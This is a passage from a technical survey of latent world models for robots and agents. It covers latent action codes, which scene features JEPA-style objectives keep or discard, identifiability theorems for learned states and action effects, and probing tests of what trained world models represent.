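
Individual numbers in OneLA's codes look unusually meaningful. On game video, a classifier scored 65.26 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, when it used just one number for each action, and 67.08 when it used all 32. The gap between using one number and using all of them was about 5 points for AdaWorld and 7 for OLaF.

One likely reason is that OneLA's training penalises the sum of the numbers' absolute values. If a step forward has the code $(1,0)$, the sum is 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71,0.71)$, which has a sum of 1.41, so the penalty favours describing common movements with few nonzero numbers. Because the directions are perpendicular and have fixed length, the model cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers and stretching the directions. Even so, *OneLA* rightly does not assign meanings to the directions, because the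 penalty rewards short descriptions of common changes, whether they come from the agent, the camera or another object.

A code's apparent meaning can also come from the forward model. Someone who watched the partly trained Native LAM might have named the moving code "reach for the cup", although the code came from a clip of an arm grasping a tissue and the generator had supplied the cup from learned patterns. To justify a name such as "move left", a person would need to apply the code to many starting frames and check that the agent moves left in each, while things it doesn't control continue as before.

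Even a code that passes this check describes how the agent moved, which can differ from the command it was carrying out. A robot pushing against a wall gets the same code as a robot standing still, because the two look the same on video.

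## Features the agent cannot change but needs

Latent actions describe how an agent moved, but the right movement can depend on things the agent cannot change. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts the contents of a scene by whether the agent can change them and whether they affect its reward. For a driver, this gives four kinds of feature.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
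|---|---|---|
| The driver can change it | The car's speed and position | The music in the car |
| The driver cannot change it | A traffic light | Distant scenery |

A traffic light is a hard case because the agent cannot control it but needs to know its state. A latent split only by controllability groups the light with the scenery, and an inverse model tends to leave out both. Rakelly and colleagues found that in the paddle game catcher, an encoder trained with an inverse model captured the falling fruit's position poorly, and agents using its latent learned more slowly and reached lower final scores.

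### An experiment with one unpredictable bit

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) uses a small artificial version of the traffic light. The main images are greyscale and 12 × 12 pixels. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows one bit, and the background is a striped pattern whose shifts are fully predictable. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise.

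The bit stays the same at the next step with an adjustable probability $p$. At $p=1$ it never changes, and at $p=0.5$ it is a fresh coin flip each time. The bit determines the reward at every value of $p$, so a difference in relevance can't explain why an encoder would keep it at one value and lose it at another. The main experiments use $p=0.5$.

A JEPA's training objective favors leaving out such a bit. If one latent coordinate records it as −1 or 1, the best prediction of the next value is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. Omitting the coordinate removes that error, and the background provides enough variety to prevent collapse.

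Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture with six objectives. One reconstructs the image. The other five predict latents: a plain JEPA, one that also receives the action, two that also learn to infer the action (which Pendharkar describes as controllability-based and inverse dynamics), and one that also predicts the reward.

Three measures show what each latent contains. The first is the accuracy of a linear probe for the bit. Chance is 0.5, and Pendharkar counts 0.75 or more as retention. The second estimates the mutual information between the latent and the bit, which cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The third is effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the latent varies. It distinguishes a latent that has lost one feature from one that has collapsed.

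The table gives the probe's accuracy, with the standard deviation over three seeds, for the main images and for a second environment with a drifting texture and a marker for the agent.

| Training | Main images | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| JEPA given the action | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| JEPA, controllability-based | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
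| JEPA, inverse dynamics | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| JEPA with reward | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

On the main images, the four reward-free JEPAs kept essentially no information about the bit, although their latents were otherwise rich, with an effective rank between 38 and 42.

The second environment is noisier. Pendharkar suggests that in some runs the random actions happened to carry information about the bit. That seems doubtful if those runs also used 20,000 transitions, because in 95% of data sets that size, two independent coin flips would agree between about 49.3% and 50.7% of the time.

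Reconstruction kept the bit because it kept everything, including bits that had no effect on the reward. The version trained with reward scored 1.00 on relevant bits, whether or not the agent could change them, and about 0.51 on irrelevant ones. The controllability-based version averaged 0.67 on controllable bits, relevant or not, but only because one seed reached 1.00 while the other two stayed near chance.

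Enlarging the plain JEPA's latent from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised its accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. A few reward labels helped much more, raising accuracy to 0.72 with labels on 1% of transitions, 0.77 with 2% and 1.00 with 5%. The 2% result barely passes the threshold, so 5%, or 1,000 labelled transitions, is a better guide to how many labels the model needed to retain the feature reliably.

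### From a coin flip to a traffic light

These reward labels are unusually informative. If the agent has two actions, the action and the reward together reveal the bit, so a reward label is as good as a label of the bit. A driver who runs a red light often gets no immediate penalty, so learning about traffic lights from rewards would probably take many more labels.

Real traffic lights are also much more predictable. A light that changes every 30 seconds, filmed at ten frames per second, has about a 0.997 probability of staying the same from one frame to the next. In a third environment, the plain JEPA recovered the bit perfectly at $p=1$ but with 0.61 accuracy at $p=0.5$. A model that predicts one frame ahead might therefore keep a traffic light's state without any reward.

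Unpredictability may not be the whole explanation, even in the toy images. Pendharkar expected every objective to keep a bit that is both controllable and relevant, but the JEPA given the action scored only 0.51 on it. The action determines how that bit changes, so this model could have predicted it, and keeping it would not have raised the prediction error. But nothing in the loss required the model to keep the bit, and the background may have been enough to satisfy the objective.

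Rakelly and colleagues proved that a latent is sufficient for any task whose reward depends only on the state, provided that the latent and the action together carry as much information as possible about the next latent. The theorem doesn't rule out this result, because Pendharkar's reward depends on whether the action matches the bit. A match also leaves no trace in the next image. By contrast, if running a red light usually led to a visible crash, a model would need the light's color to predict the following frames.

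The inverse model also kept the bit when Pendharkar replaced the random actions with mostly correct ones, which depend on the bit. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 1.00. Similarly, an encoder trained on logs of good drivers, who brake at red lights, could learn to record the light.

Pendharkar's experiments all use tiny synthetic environments and three seeds, and they measure what the latent retains without training a policy on it. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic evidence. It adds an attention module to DreamerV3 to select which parts of an image enter the latent. By default, an inverse model trains the module to favor regions the agent changes, and a contrastive loss trains it to favor content that stays similar within an episode but differs between episodes.

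In a task where the agent swings a cup to catch a ball, the default system scored 98 with random video frames in the background and 114 with ordinary video. The ball moves only passively, so neither signal directs attention to it. Letting reward prediction guide the attention as well raised the scores to 303 and 304. In Reacher, where the target stays still throughout an episode, the default system scored 690 with random frames but 391 with ordinary video. The ordinary video, which is also consistent within an episode, apparently drew attention away from the target. Adding reward prediction lowered the score with random frames to 657 but raised the score with ordinary video to 789.

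But discarding unpredictable content is often useful. In experiments reported in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), the robustness advantage of predicting latents over predicting observations grew as noise increased and plans got longer. That noise was irrelevant to the task, unlike Pendharkar's bit.

### Designs that use both controllability and reward

Wang and colleagues' Denoised MDP separates the state into a part $x$ that the agent plans with, a part $y$ that evolves independently, and a part $z$ that has no effect on the reward or on the other two. Leaving out $z$, the model is

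$$p(x'\mid x,a)\,p(y'\mid y),\qquad r=r_x(x)+r_y(y).$$

The agent can ignore $y$ even though it affects the reward, because $r_y$ adds the same amount whatever the agent does. In Wang and colleagues' example, someone opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is best in any weather.

A traffic light doesn't fit this pattern, because the penalty for crossing on red depends on the light and the car's position together and can't be written as a sum of separate terms. The light therefore has to go into $x$, which Wang and colleagues describe as controllable and reward-relevant. They also mention traffic lights as something uncontrollable that an agent may not be able to ignore.

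The model is trained to reconstruct the images and rewards from all the parts, with an extra penalty on the information in $x$ so that $x$ doesn't encode everything. In one test, a robot had to press a button to turn a television's picture green, while the programme changed, the lights flickered and the camera shook. Reconstructions from $x$ tracked only the arm, the button, a desk lamp that the button controlled, and how green the picture was. On three simulated movement tasks with video backgrounds, policies averaged 598 points, compared with 228 for the original Dreamer. Without distractors, they averaged 801, compared with 849 for Dreamer.

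In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) kept all four kinds of feature in separate groups and gave the policy the two groups relevant to reward. They argue that an agent needs uncontrollable features. When driving, for example, it needs to track other vehicles, which can affect its car and respond to it. This corrects the broad claim that optimal control needs only controllable features, but it doesn't contradict the narrower argument about additive rewards. In the television task, a policy using both relevant groups did better than one using only the controllable relevant group or one using all four.

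### CausalDreamer

Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, added the same four groups to a world model that had already been through large-scale training. Its tokenizer, the network that compresses each frame into a latent $v_t$, stays frozen. Four new networks re-encode that latent into groups of equal size. The two "controllable" groups also receive the previous action, and a reward predictor uses only the two "reward-relevant" groups. With $z_t$ for all four groups together and $Q$ for a decoder back to the original latent, the loss is

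$$\mathcal L=\|Q(z_t)-v_t\|^2+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reward}}.$$

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter dynamics model to predict the new latent. They tested planning on 20 tasks, scaling the scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
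| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

A control model with the same amount of extra training but without the four groups scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But most of the gain comes from one task, turning a finger-operated spinner. Without that task, the gap shrinks from 0.024 to 0.008. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task and report no significance tests.

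On the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better with both changed backgrounds and with a changed object, but 0.020 to 0.120 worse with all three changed mazes. The agent can't change maze walls but needs them, so the method did worst where it had to adapt to new features of this kind. In the new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions.

Jha and colleagues tested the separation by replaying identical episodes with two different backgrounds. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original latent. This is decent evidence that the relevant groups are less sensitive to backgrounds. They did not test whether the irrelevant groups stay the same when something relevant changes.

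The evidence for the controllable groups is weaker. Jha and colleagues did not test whether these groups capture what actions change, and receiving the action as input doesn't force a group to represent the action's effects. The "uncontrollable" groups can still encode the robot because they take the whole frame as input. In the fine-tuned dynamics model, the action can influence the prediction of every group.

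The four groups also cannot restore anything the frozen tokenizer lost. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, warn that compressing images into discrete codes can lose small but important details, such as a distant traffic light. CausalDreamer's tokenizer uses continuous numbers, but it also compresses images. Reconstruction kept Pendharkar's bit easily, but the patch covered a sixteenth of the image, far more than a distant traffic light would.

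### Does reward tie the latent to one task?

The main objection to using reward is that it makes the representation depend on the task. If a robot's reward depends only on reaching its charging dock, nothing trains its encoder to record what is on the television. If someone later asked the robot to tell them when the news starts, the encoder would need retraining. Pendharkar's reward-trained encoder has this problem, since it lost the bits that didn't affect its reward.

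The objection is correct, but reward-free training also favors some tasks over others. An inverse model suits tasks that involve only what the agent controls, and a JEPA suits tasks that involve only what is predictable. As Zhang and colleagues point out, observations alone cannot show whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that a representation that serves every possible reward needs at least as much information as the smallest one that maximizes their forward objective. If they are right, an encoder meant for every task has to keep everything that is predictable, including irrelevant scenery.

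I think the dependence on reward is an acceptable drawback for a robot with a known job, but reward should supplement other training signals. Islam and Huber (2026) note in *TaskSense* that reward prediction alone is a weak signal and often produces poor visual representations. Training on many tasks might make the latent more general, but the CausalDreamer results don't support this, since the model failed in new environments even though its training data covered 200 tasks.

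### When the latent looks complete

The latent of Pendharkar's plain JEPA varies in about 40 directions, but inspecting it would not reveal that the one feature determining the reward is missing. A driving model with the same fault would have the same latent for a red light and a green one, so finding no red light in the latent would not be evidence that the road ahead was clear.

Group names can also mislead a reader about where to find a feature. In a task where a cart balances a pole, Liu and colleagues' model put the pole's angle in the "uncontrollable" group, although the task is to control that angle. It did so because the label refers to a single time step, and a push moves the cart first and the pole one step later. In the television task, the model put the greenness of the screen in the "reward-irrelevant" group, although the reward depends directly on it. Liu and colleagues explain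 that the greenness adds nothing to the model's prediction of the reward once the model has the information that the arm is pressing the button.

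## When the learned state and action effects match the true ones

A latent can contain all the information about the world but mix the true variables together, and a model with the right variables can still predict the effects of actions incorrectly. Two theorems from 2026 give conditions under which a JEPA learns the right state variables, and the second also covers the effects of actions.

### Recovering the state up to a rotation

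*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, the action-free method from which LeWorldModel takes its SIGReg penalty. LeJEPA has no predictor and trains only an encoder, which learns to give successive images similar latents while keeping the latents as a whole close to an isotropic Gaussian distribution.

The theorem assumes that the true state $z$ consists of independent numbers, each following a standard bell curve, and that each number drifts in the same way:

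$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta.$$

Here $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The camera turns the state into an image in an unknown and possibly very nonlinear way. Let $h(z)$ be the encoder's latent for the image of $z$. If the latents are exactly Gaussian, the loss $\mathbb E\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2$ is minimized only when $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

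The proof shows that encoding the state nonlinearly makes successive latents less correlated. Suppose $\rho=0.9$. A latent coordinate equal to $z_1$ then has a correlation of 0.9 between successive images. A coordinate built from the square of $z_1$ has a correlation of $0.9^2=0.81$, and the corresponding cubic has $0.9^3=0.729$. Every function of the state is a sum of such terms, so the best encoder uses only the linear ones. The Gaussian constraint then forces the linear map to be a rotation.

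Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for worlds with independent factors, additive noise and a distribution that doesn't change over time. If the loss constrains only the covariance of the latents, every optimal encoder is linear only if the state is Gaussian.

They tested the theory on images of Reacher's two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian with small random changes between images, a linear map from the angles explained 95% of the variance in the latents, and a linear map from the latents explained the angles equally well. When they instead used recordings of a trained policy moving the arm towards goals, the angles explained at most 50% of the variance in the latents. A linear probe predicting the angles from the latents did better, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist when the paired images were eight frames apart. With successive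 frames, it couldn't recover the wrist angle at all.

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by non-Gaussian data. Klindt and colleagues scored every encoder on images with Gaussian joint angles, which differ from the images used to train the policy-trained encoders. The shoulder had also turned past half a circle in 13.6% of the policy data, and an angle looks the same in an image as that angle plus a full turn. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the policy data violates several assumptions at once. They advise collecting data with something close to a random walk in every direction.

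### Adding the effects of actions

The July 2026 paper by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extends this argument to models that receive actions. The true state now follows

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\xi_t,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ describes what actions do, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise independent of both state and action. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and each image determines the state. The model learns an encoder and a predictor $F$ by minimising

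$$\mathbb E\,\|h(z_{t+1})-F(h(z_t),a_t)\|^2,$$

again with the latents held to a standard Gaussian.

Whether this works depends on two numbers, both of which depend on the policy that collected the data. The state margin is

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{rep}}=\lambda_{\min}(R)-\lambda_{\max}(R)^2,\qquad R=\mathrm{Cov}(Az_t+Ba_t).$$

Every direction of the next state has variance 1, so the eigenvalues of $R$ are the shares of that variance that the present state and action can predict. For a curved feature, such as the square of a coordinate, they can predict at most a share $\lambda_{\max}(R)^2$ of the variance. If the state margin is positive, even the least predictable direction of the true state is more predictable than any curved feature.

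The action margin measures how much the actions vary once the state is known:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}=\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb E_z[\mathrm{Cov}(a\mid z)]\big).$$

It is zero if, in some direction, the state fully determines the action. (It is unrelated to the $\rho$ in the first theorem.)

When both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimise the loss satisfy

$$h(z)=Qz,\qquad F(y,a)=QAQ^\top y+QBa$$

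for every latent $y$ and every action $a$, including actions that are rare in the data. The model has then learned the true state and the true average effect of each action, in rotated coordinates.

The first half of the proof resembles LeJEPA's. The best predictor outputs the average next latent, so minimising the loss means choosing the latents whose next values are most predictable. A positive state margin rules out curved features, and the Gaussian constraint then ensures that the learned latents match the true state up to a rotation $Q$. The predictor must therefore equal $Q(Az+Ba)$ on the logged data. A positive action margin means the log covers every combination of state and action with positive density, so a continuous predictor that is correct on the log must be correct everywhere.

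### An example with one number

Suppose $z$ is a robot's distance to the right of the middle of a corridor, the action $a$ is a sideways push, and

$$z'=0.8z+0.5a+\text{noise}.$$

During data collection, the policy always steers back towards the middle by choosing $a=-z$. Substituting this gives

$$z'=0.8z-0.5z+\text{noise}=0.3z+\text{noise}.$$

The predictable share of the variance is $0.3^2=0.09$, so the state margin is $0.09-0.0081=0.0819$. This is positive, and the encoder can recover $z$ up to its sign. But the action margin is zero, because the state completely determines the action.

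The model $z'=0.3z$, in which actions do nothing, fits this log exactly as well as the true model, and so does $z'=-0.3a$, in which pushing right moves the robot left. More data from the same policy or a larger network would not help to choose among the three.

The models disagree when the action is different. For $a=+z$, the true value is $1.3z$, but the model without action effects predicts $0.3z$ and the backwards model predicts $-0.3z$. Low prediction error on logged data therefore doesn't show that a model correctly predicts the effects of other actions, even if its latent matches the true state.

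### How a small error on the log becomes a large one elsewhere

Real training stops short of the exact minimum. If the encoder's loss exceeds the minimum by a small enough amount $\Delta_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and the predictor's outputs differ from the best possible ones for that encoder by a mean squared error of $\Delta_{\mathrm{pred}}$, then Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\le C\,\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{enc}}}{\gamma_{\mathrm{rep}}},$$

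and that the error in the predicted average effect is at most

$$C\,\Delta_{\mathrm{pred}}+C\,(1+\|A\|^2)\,\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{enc}}}{\gamma_{\mathrm{rep}}}.$$

The constant $C$ is unspecified, so these bounds show how the errors scale but not how large they are. The bounds also cover only actions drawn from the logging policy, so the action margin doesn't appear in them.

For other actions, the margin matters a great deal. Suppose the corridor robot adds a little random exploration, so that $a=-\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,z+\sigma\eta$ with $\sigma=0.1$. The action margin is then $\sigma^2=0.01$, and the theorem applies. But a model in which actions do nothing has an error only 0.0025, or 0.3%, above the unavoidable noise of about 0.906. One could easily mistake this difference for imperfect training. If the actions instead vary around the policy's usual choice with variance 1, the model's excess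 error is 0.25, a hundred times larger.

The theorem shows that, for any excess error $\delta$ on the log, there is a predictor whose error on these more varied actions is $\delta/\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$, but it does not show that training will produce it.

### Four distorted views of the same state

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions with states, actions and observations of two numbers each. They distorted the state in four ways, using a spiral, a parabola, a sine curve and a combination of waves. In the parabolic version, the learner receives $(z_1,\ z_2+0.75z_1^2)$. These observations are much simpler than images, but the encoder must still undo a nonlinear change of coordinates. They ran each setting five times, with 100,000 transitions per run.

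In the first test, the most predictable direction had a predictable share of 0.6, and the other direction's share ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. The state margin is positive when the second share exceeds $0.6^2=0.36$. For all four distortions, errors in both the state and the transitions fell as the second share rose, but they didn't change abruptly at 0.36. A positive margin is therefore sufficient for recovery but apparently not necessary. One likely reason is that the square of a Gaussian coordinate isn't Gaussian, so an encoder can't simply substitute it for a less predictable coordinate.

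The second test varied the amount of exploration $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of actions the same, so a histogram of the logged actions would look identical at every setting. With $\sigma=0$, the models recovered the state and predicted the results of logged actions accurately, but made large errors on other actions. More exploration reduced those errors and improved the estimates of both $A$ and $B$.

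For each of 180 goals, the models then chose among 210 six-step plans, each repeating one action. With little exploration in the training data, the chosen plans often ended far from where the model predicted. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as exploration increased, and was almost zero at the highest settings.

### What a rotation leaves readable

A rotation does little harm to a probe or a planner. A linear probe can undo it, given some labelled states. Rotation also preserves distances, since $\|Qz-Qz_{\text{goal}}\|=\|z-z_{\text{goal}}\|$, so a planner that looks for the state nearest to a goal makes the same choices with or without it. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any cost function that rotation leaves unchanged. But to apply a rule such as "keep the gripper below one metre", someone first has to find the direction in the latent space that corresponds to height.

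A single coordinate of the learned state need not correspond to any one property of the scene. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one latent coordinate mixes the two positions, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife.

The gap can be large in models trained on images. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) trained a nonlinear probe on the latents of PLDM, an earlier JEPA, and recovered the state of a simulated environment called OGB with an $R^2$ of 0.989. But when they paired each latent coordinate with the state variable it matched best, the average correlation was only 0.485.

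They prove that an action-conditioned JEPA can recover the separate variables if at least $2d+1$ actions change the dynamics of the $d$ variables in sufficiently different ways. For five variables, that means 11 actions. In their Gaussian version, the actions must change both where each variable goes on average and how noisy its movement is. A command such as "roll left" would have to change how random the robot's position is, as well as its average position. Zhang and colleagues' model has the same noise for every action, so it fails this condition, and its unresolved rotation is consistent with this result.

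Zheng and colleagues instead remove the rotation after training. They look for the rotation in which the observed quantities depend on the fewest latents. If one latent affects only quantities 1 and 2, and another only quantities 3 and 4, a mixture of the two affects all four, so unmixing them leaves fewer dependencies. This determines every coordinate except its sign and position in the list, provided no two latents affect exactly the same set of quantities. That condition looks hard to satisfy in raw pixels, because a cup and a knife that can each lie anywhere on a table can affect the same pixels, though at different times. ACF, which compares each action with doing nothing, uses the actions to separate the coordinates instead.

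### How far the assumptions are from a real robot

An image rarely determines the whole state, since a single frame doesn't show speed or hidden objects. When Liu and colleagues progressively removed observed coordinates in simulation, the average matched correlation fell from 0.958 to 0.531.

Linear dynamics can't represent walls or contacts, because $Ba$ adds the same movement for a given action in every state. They can be a reasonable approximation for small movements in open space, but a robot learns little about pushing a block from a model that predicts the same effect for an action whether or not the robot is touching the block.

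The state margin is also a demanding condition. If one direction of the state is 99% predictable, every other direction has to be more than 98% predictable. With a television showing white noise, one direction has a predictable share of zero, so the margin can't be positive. A television with a predictable picture may satisfy the condition, but the theorem then guarantees that the latent will contain the picture too, so recovering the true state is a different aim from keeping only what the agent controls.

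Both theorems also assume that the latent has exactly as many numbers as the state. LeWorldModel's latent has 192, far more than the position of an arm or a block requires. In Klindt and colleagues' experiments, an encoder with 16 outputs still recovered an eight-number state almost perfectly. In their two-number spiral test, though, the encoder filled the spare outputs with curved functions of the state. Recovery stayed high, but a spare output in such a latent would be especially hard to interpret.

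### When the operator knows more than the model

Varied actions aren't enough if whoever chose them had information that the model lacks, as the operator who avoided wet floors did. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it.

In the corridor example, let the dynamics again be $z'=0.8z+0.5a+\xi$, but suppose the operator feels the disturbance $\xi$ and chooses $a=-\xi+\eta$, where $\eta$ is independent random variation of the same size. Given the action, the average disturbance is $-a/2$. The average next state in the log is therefore $0.8z+0.5a-0.5a=0.8z$, so actions again appear to have no effect, although they vary a great deal in every state. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the noise is independent of the action.

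A strict counterfactual concerns a particular past occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* proposes estimating it by adding the predicted difference between the two actions' outcomes to the outcome that actually occurred. Suppose the corridor robot starts at $z=1$, takes $a=-1$ and ends at 0.7. The true model predicts 0.3 for that action and 1.3 for $a=+1$, so the estimate for $a=+1$ on that occasion is $0.7+(1.3-0.3)=1.7$. The model without action effects would give 0.7.

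On four simulators, this correction raised the explained variance in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The correction assumes that the disturbance adds to the effect of the action. It fails for a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command, because the wear changes the effect of the action.

### Action effects in trained models

The theorems describe idealised learners, but several studies from autumn 2026 measured how trained models respond to changed actions. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) restored a simulator to the same starting state and ran many alternative plans from it. They then split each model's error into the error in the average outcome over all the plans and the error in how each plan's outcome differs from that average.

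The split matters because a model with a larger error can still pick the better plan. Suppose two plans end at 5 and 7, and the goal is 7. A model that predicts 2 and 4 has a mean squared error of 9 but still picks the right plan. A model that predicts 6.1 and 5.9 has an error of only 1.21 but picks the wrong one. An error in the average can also change the choice, for instance by shifting the predictions past the goal.

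Min and colleagues compared four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 plans for each. They split prediction error into error in the average outcome across plans and error in the differences between plans. Error in the average was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the average, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher, correcting the average helped more. So the error that matters most for planning varies, and it can't be identified from total prediction error.

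Models can also respond weakly to actions when the consequences are plainly visible. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) found that replacing the action changed a JEPA's prediction much less than a random nudge to the encoded state did. The nudge was the same size as the change the new action should have caused. The study didn't test whether the new action moved the prediction in the right direction.

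*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searched for alternatives to the actions in the training logs of LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model. Some alternatives gave a lower prediction error than the action actually taken, even though they led to different physical outcomes. Almost any imperfect model will fit some outcomes slightly better with a slightly wrong action, which weakens this evidence. The finding matters more if the better-fitting action has a very different outcome.

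The most direct remedy is to log more varied actions, but random exploration with a real robot is slow and sometimes dangerous. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to choose the most useful actions. It proposes plausible future states using a generator trained on video without action labels. An inverse model infers an action that should reach each state, and the world model predicts where that action would lead. The robot then tries the action for which the proposed and predicted states differ most. Across nine simulated tasks, the world model needed about half as much interaction data as with existing methods. The inverse model also learns from the scarce labelled data, so it can be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as the world model. But its task is easier, because it needs only the few features that reveal the action.

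## Testing whether the learned variables can be read and edited

A theorem can guarantee that a latent matches the true state under ideal conditions, but a trained model still needs testing. Suppose someone believes that one direction in a world model's latent records the robot's distance from the sofa. Four kinds of evidence could support this, from weakest to strongest:

1. A picture looks right. For example, a plot of the latents resembles the floor plan. A person who makes enough plots may eventually find one that does.
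2. A probe recovers the distance from the latent. The information is then present, though the model may not use it.
3. Editing the latent along that direction changes the model's next prediction. The model is then sensitive to that direction, but almost any disturbance might change the prediction.
4. The edit makes the model predict the right future, as if the robot really were a metre closer to the sofa, and leaves the rest of the room alone.

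Most of the evidence about the models described so far comes from plots and probes. Two exceptions are BISCUIT's kitchen edits, which were tested only in the decoded image, and the latent-action swap test, which showed that the codes can contain information about a robot's appearance.

### When a network has a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these intuitions into criteria. Let $w$ be the full state of a room, $\alpha(w)$ the camera image of it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that computes the latent. Let $\varphi(w)$ be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. The latent contains a world model if some simple function $g$, usually a linear one, recovers the description:

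$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w).$$

Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the description directly from the image. It is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers the description from the network's output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. Their example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked whether a review was positive, and fixing its value at one or zero made the network write positive or negative text.

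Under this definition, a system can predict accurately without having a world model, as a program could by predicting tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table. Li and colleagues note that systems called world models, including Ha and Schmidhuber's, don't necessarily contain one in this sense.

The "emergent" condition is hard to meet for a model that predicts images, because anything visible in the predicted image may be easy to read from the output. Velocity is a better test than position because a single frame doesn't show velocity.

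These criteria concern only the current state, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, also require the right dynamics. If $v$ maps latents to physical quantities, they require

$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z))=\mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z))$$

for every latent $z$. Predicting the next latent and then decoding it must give the same answer as decoding the present latent and then applying the true physics. Their definition has no action in it, but adding the same action to both sides turns it into a test of a controllable world model.

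### Probing two Atari models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models trained on the games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens from a list of 512 and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND, the diffusion model of Alonso and colleagues, produces the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang took the true positions from the game's memory and trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict them, using 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the best $R^2$ from any layer for Breakout. A negative value means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

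| Source and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better in most cases, so the models mostly store positions in a nearly linear form. DIAMOND's later layers are an exception. In one of them, a linear probe for the ball in Breakout scored −0.27, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

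The paddle result doesn't meet the "learned" condition, because a linear probe recovers the paddle just as well from raw pixels. The ball result seems to meet it, but the pixel probe may have failed on the ball because it overfitted. Each 64 × 64 color image contains 12,288 numbers, and with five-fold cross-validation each probe trained on only 8,000 frames. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0 if it doesn't overfit, but it scored about −0.5. The untrained network is also a weak control, because it failed on the paddle, which is easy to read from the pixels.

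The probe results for the ball's position are also weak evidence of what IRIS has learned about the game's dynamics. IRIS's image encoder already gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions raised it by only 0.02. Zhang did not probe for the ball's velocity, which the model needs to predict where the ball will go.

To test whether IRIS uses these directions, Zhang pushed its hidden state $h$ along a probe's direction $\hat w$:

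$$h'=h+\alpha\hat w.$$

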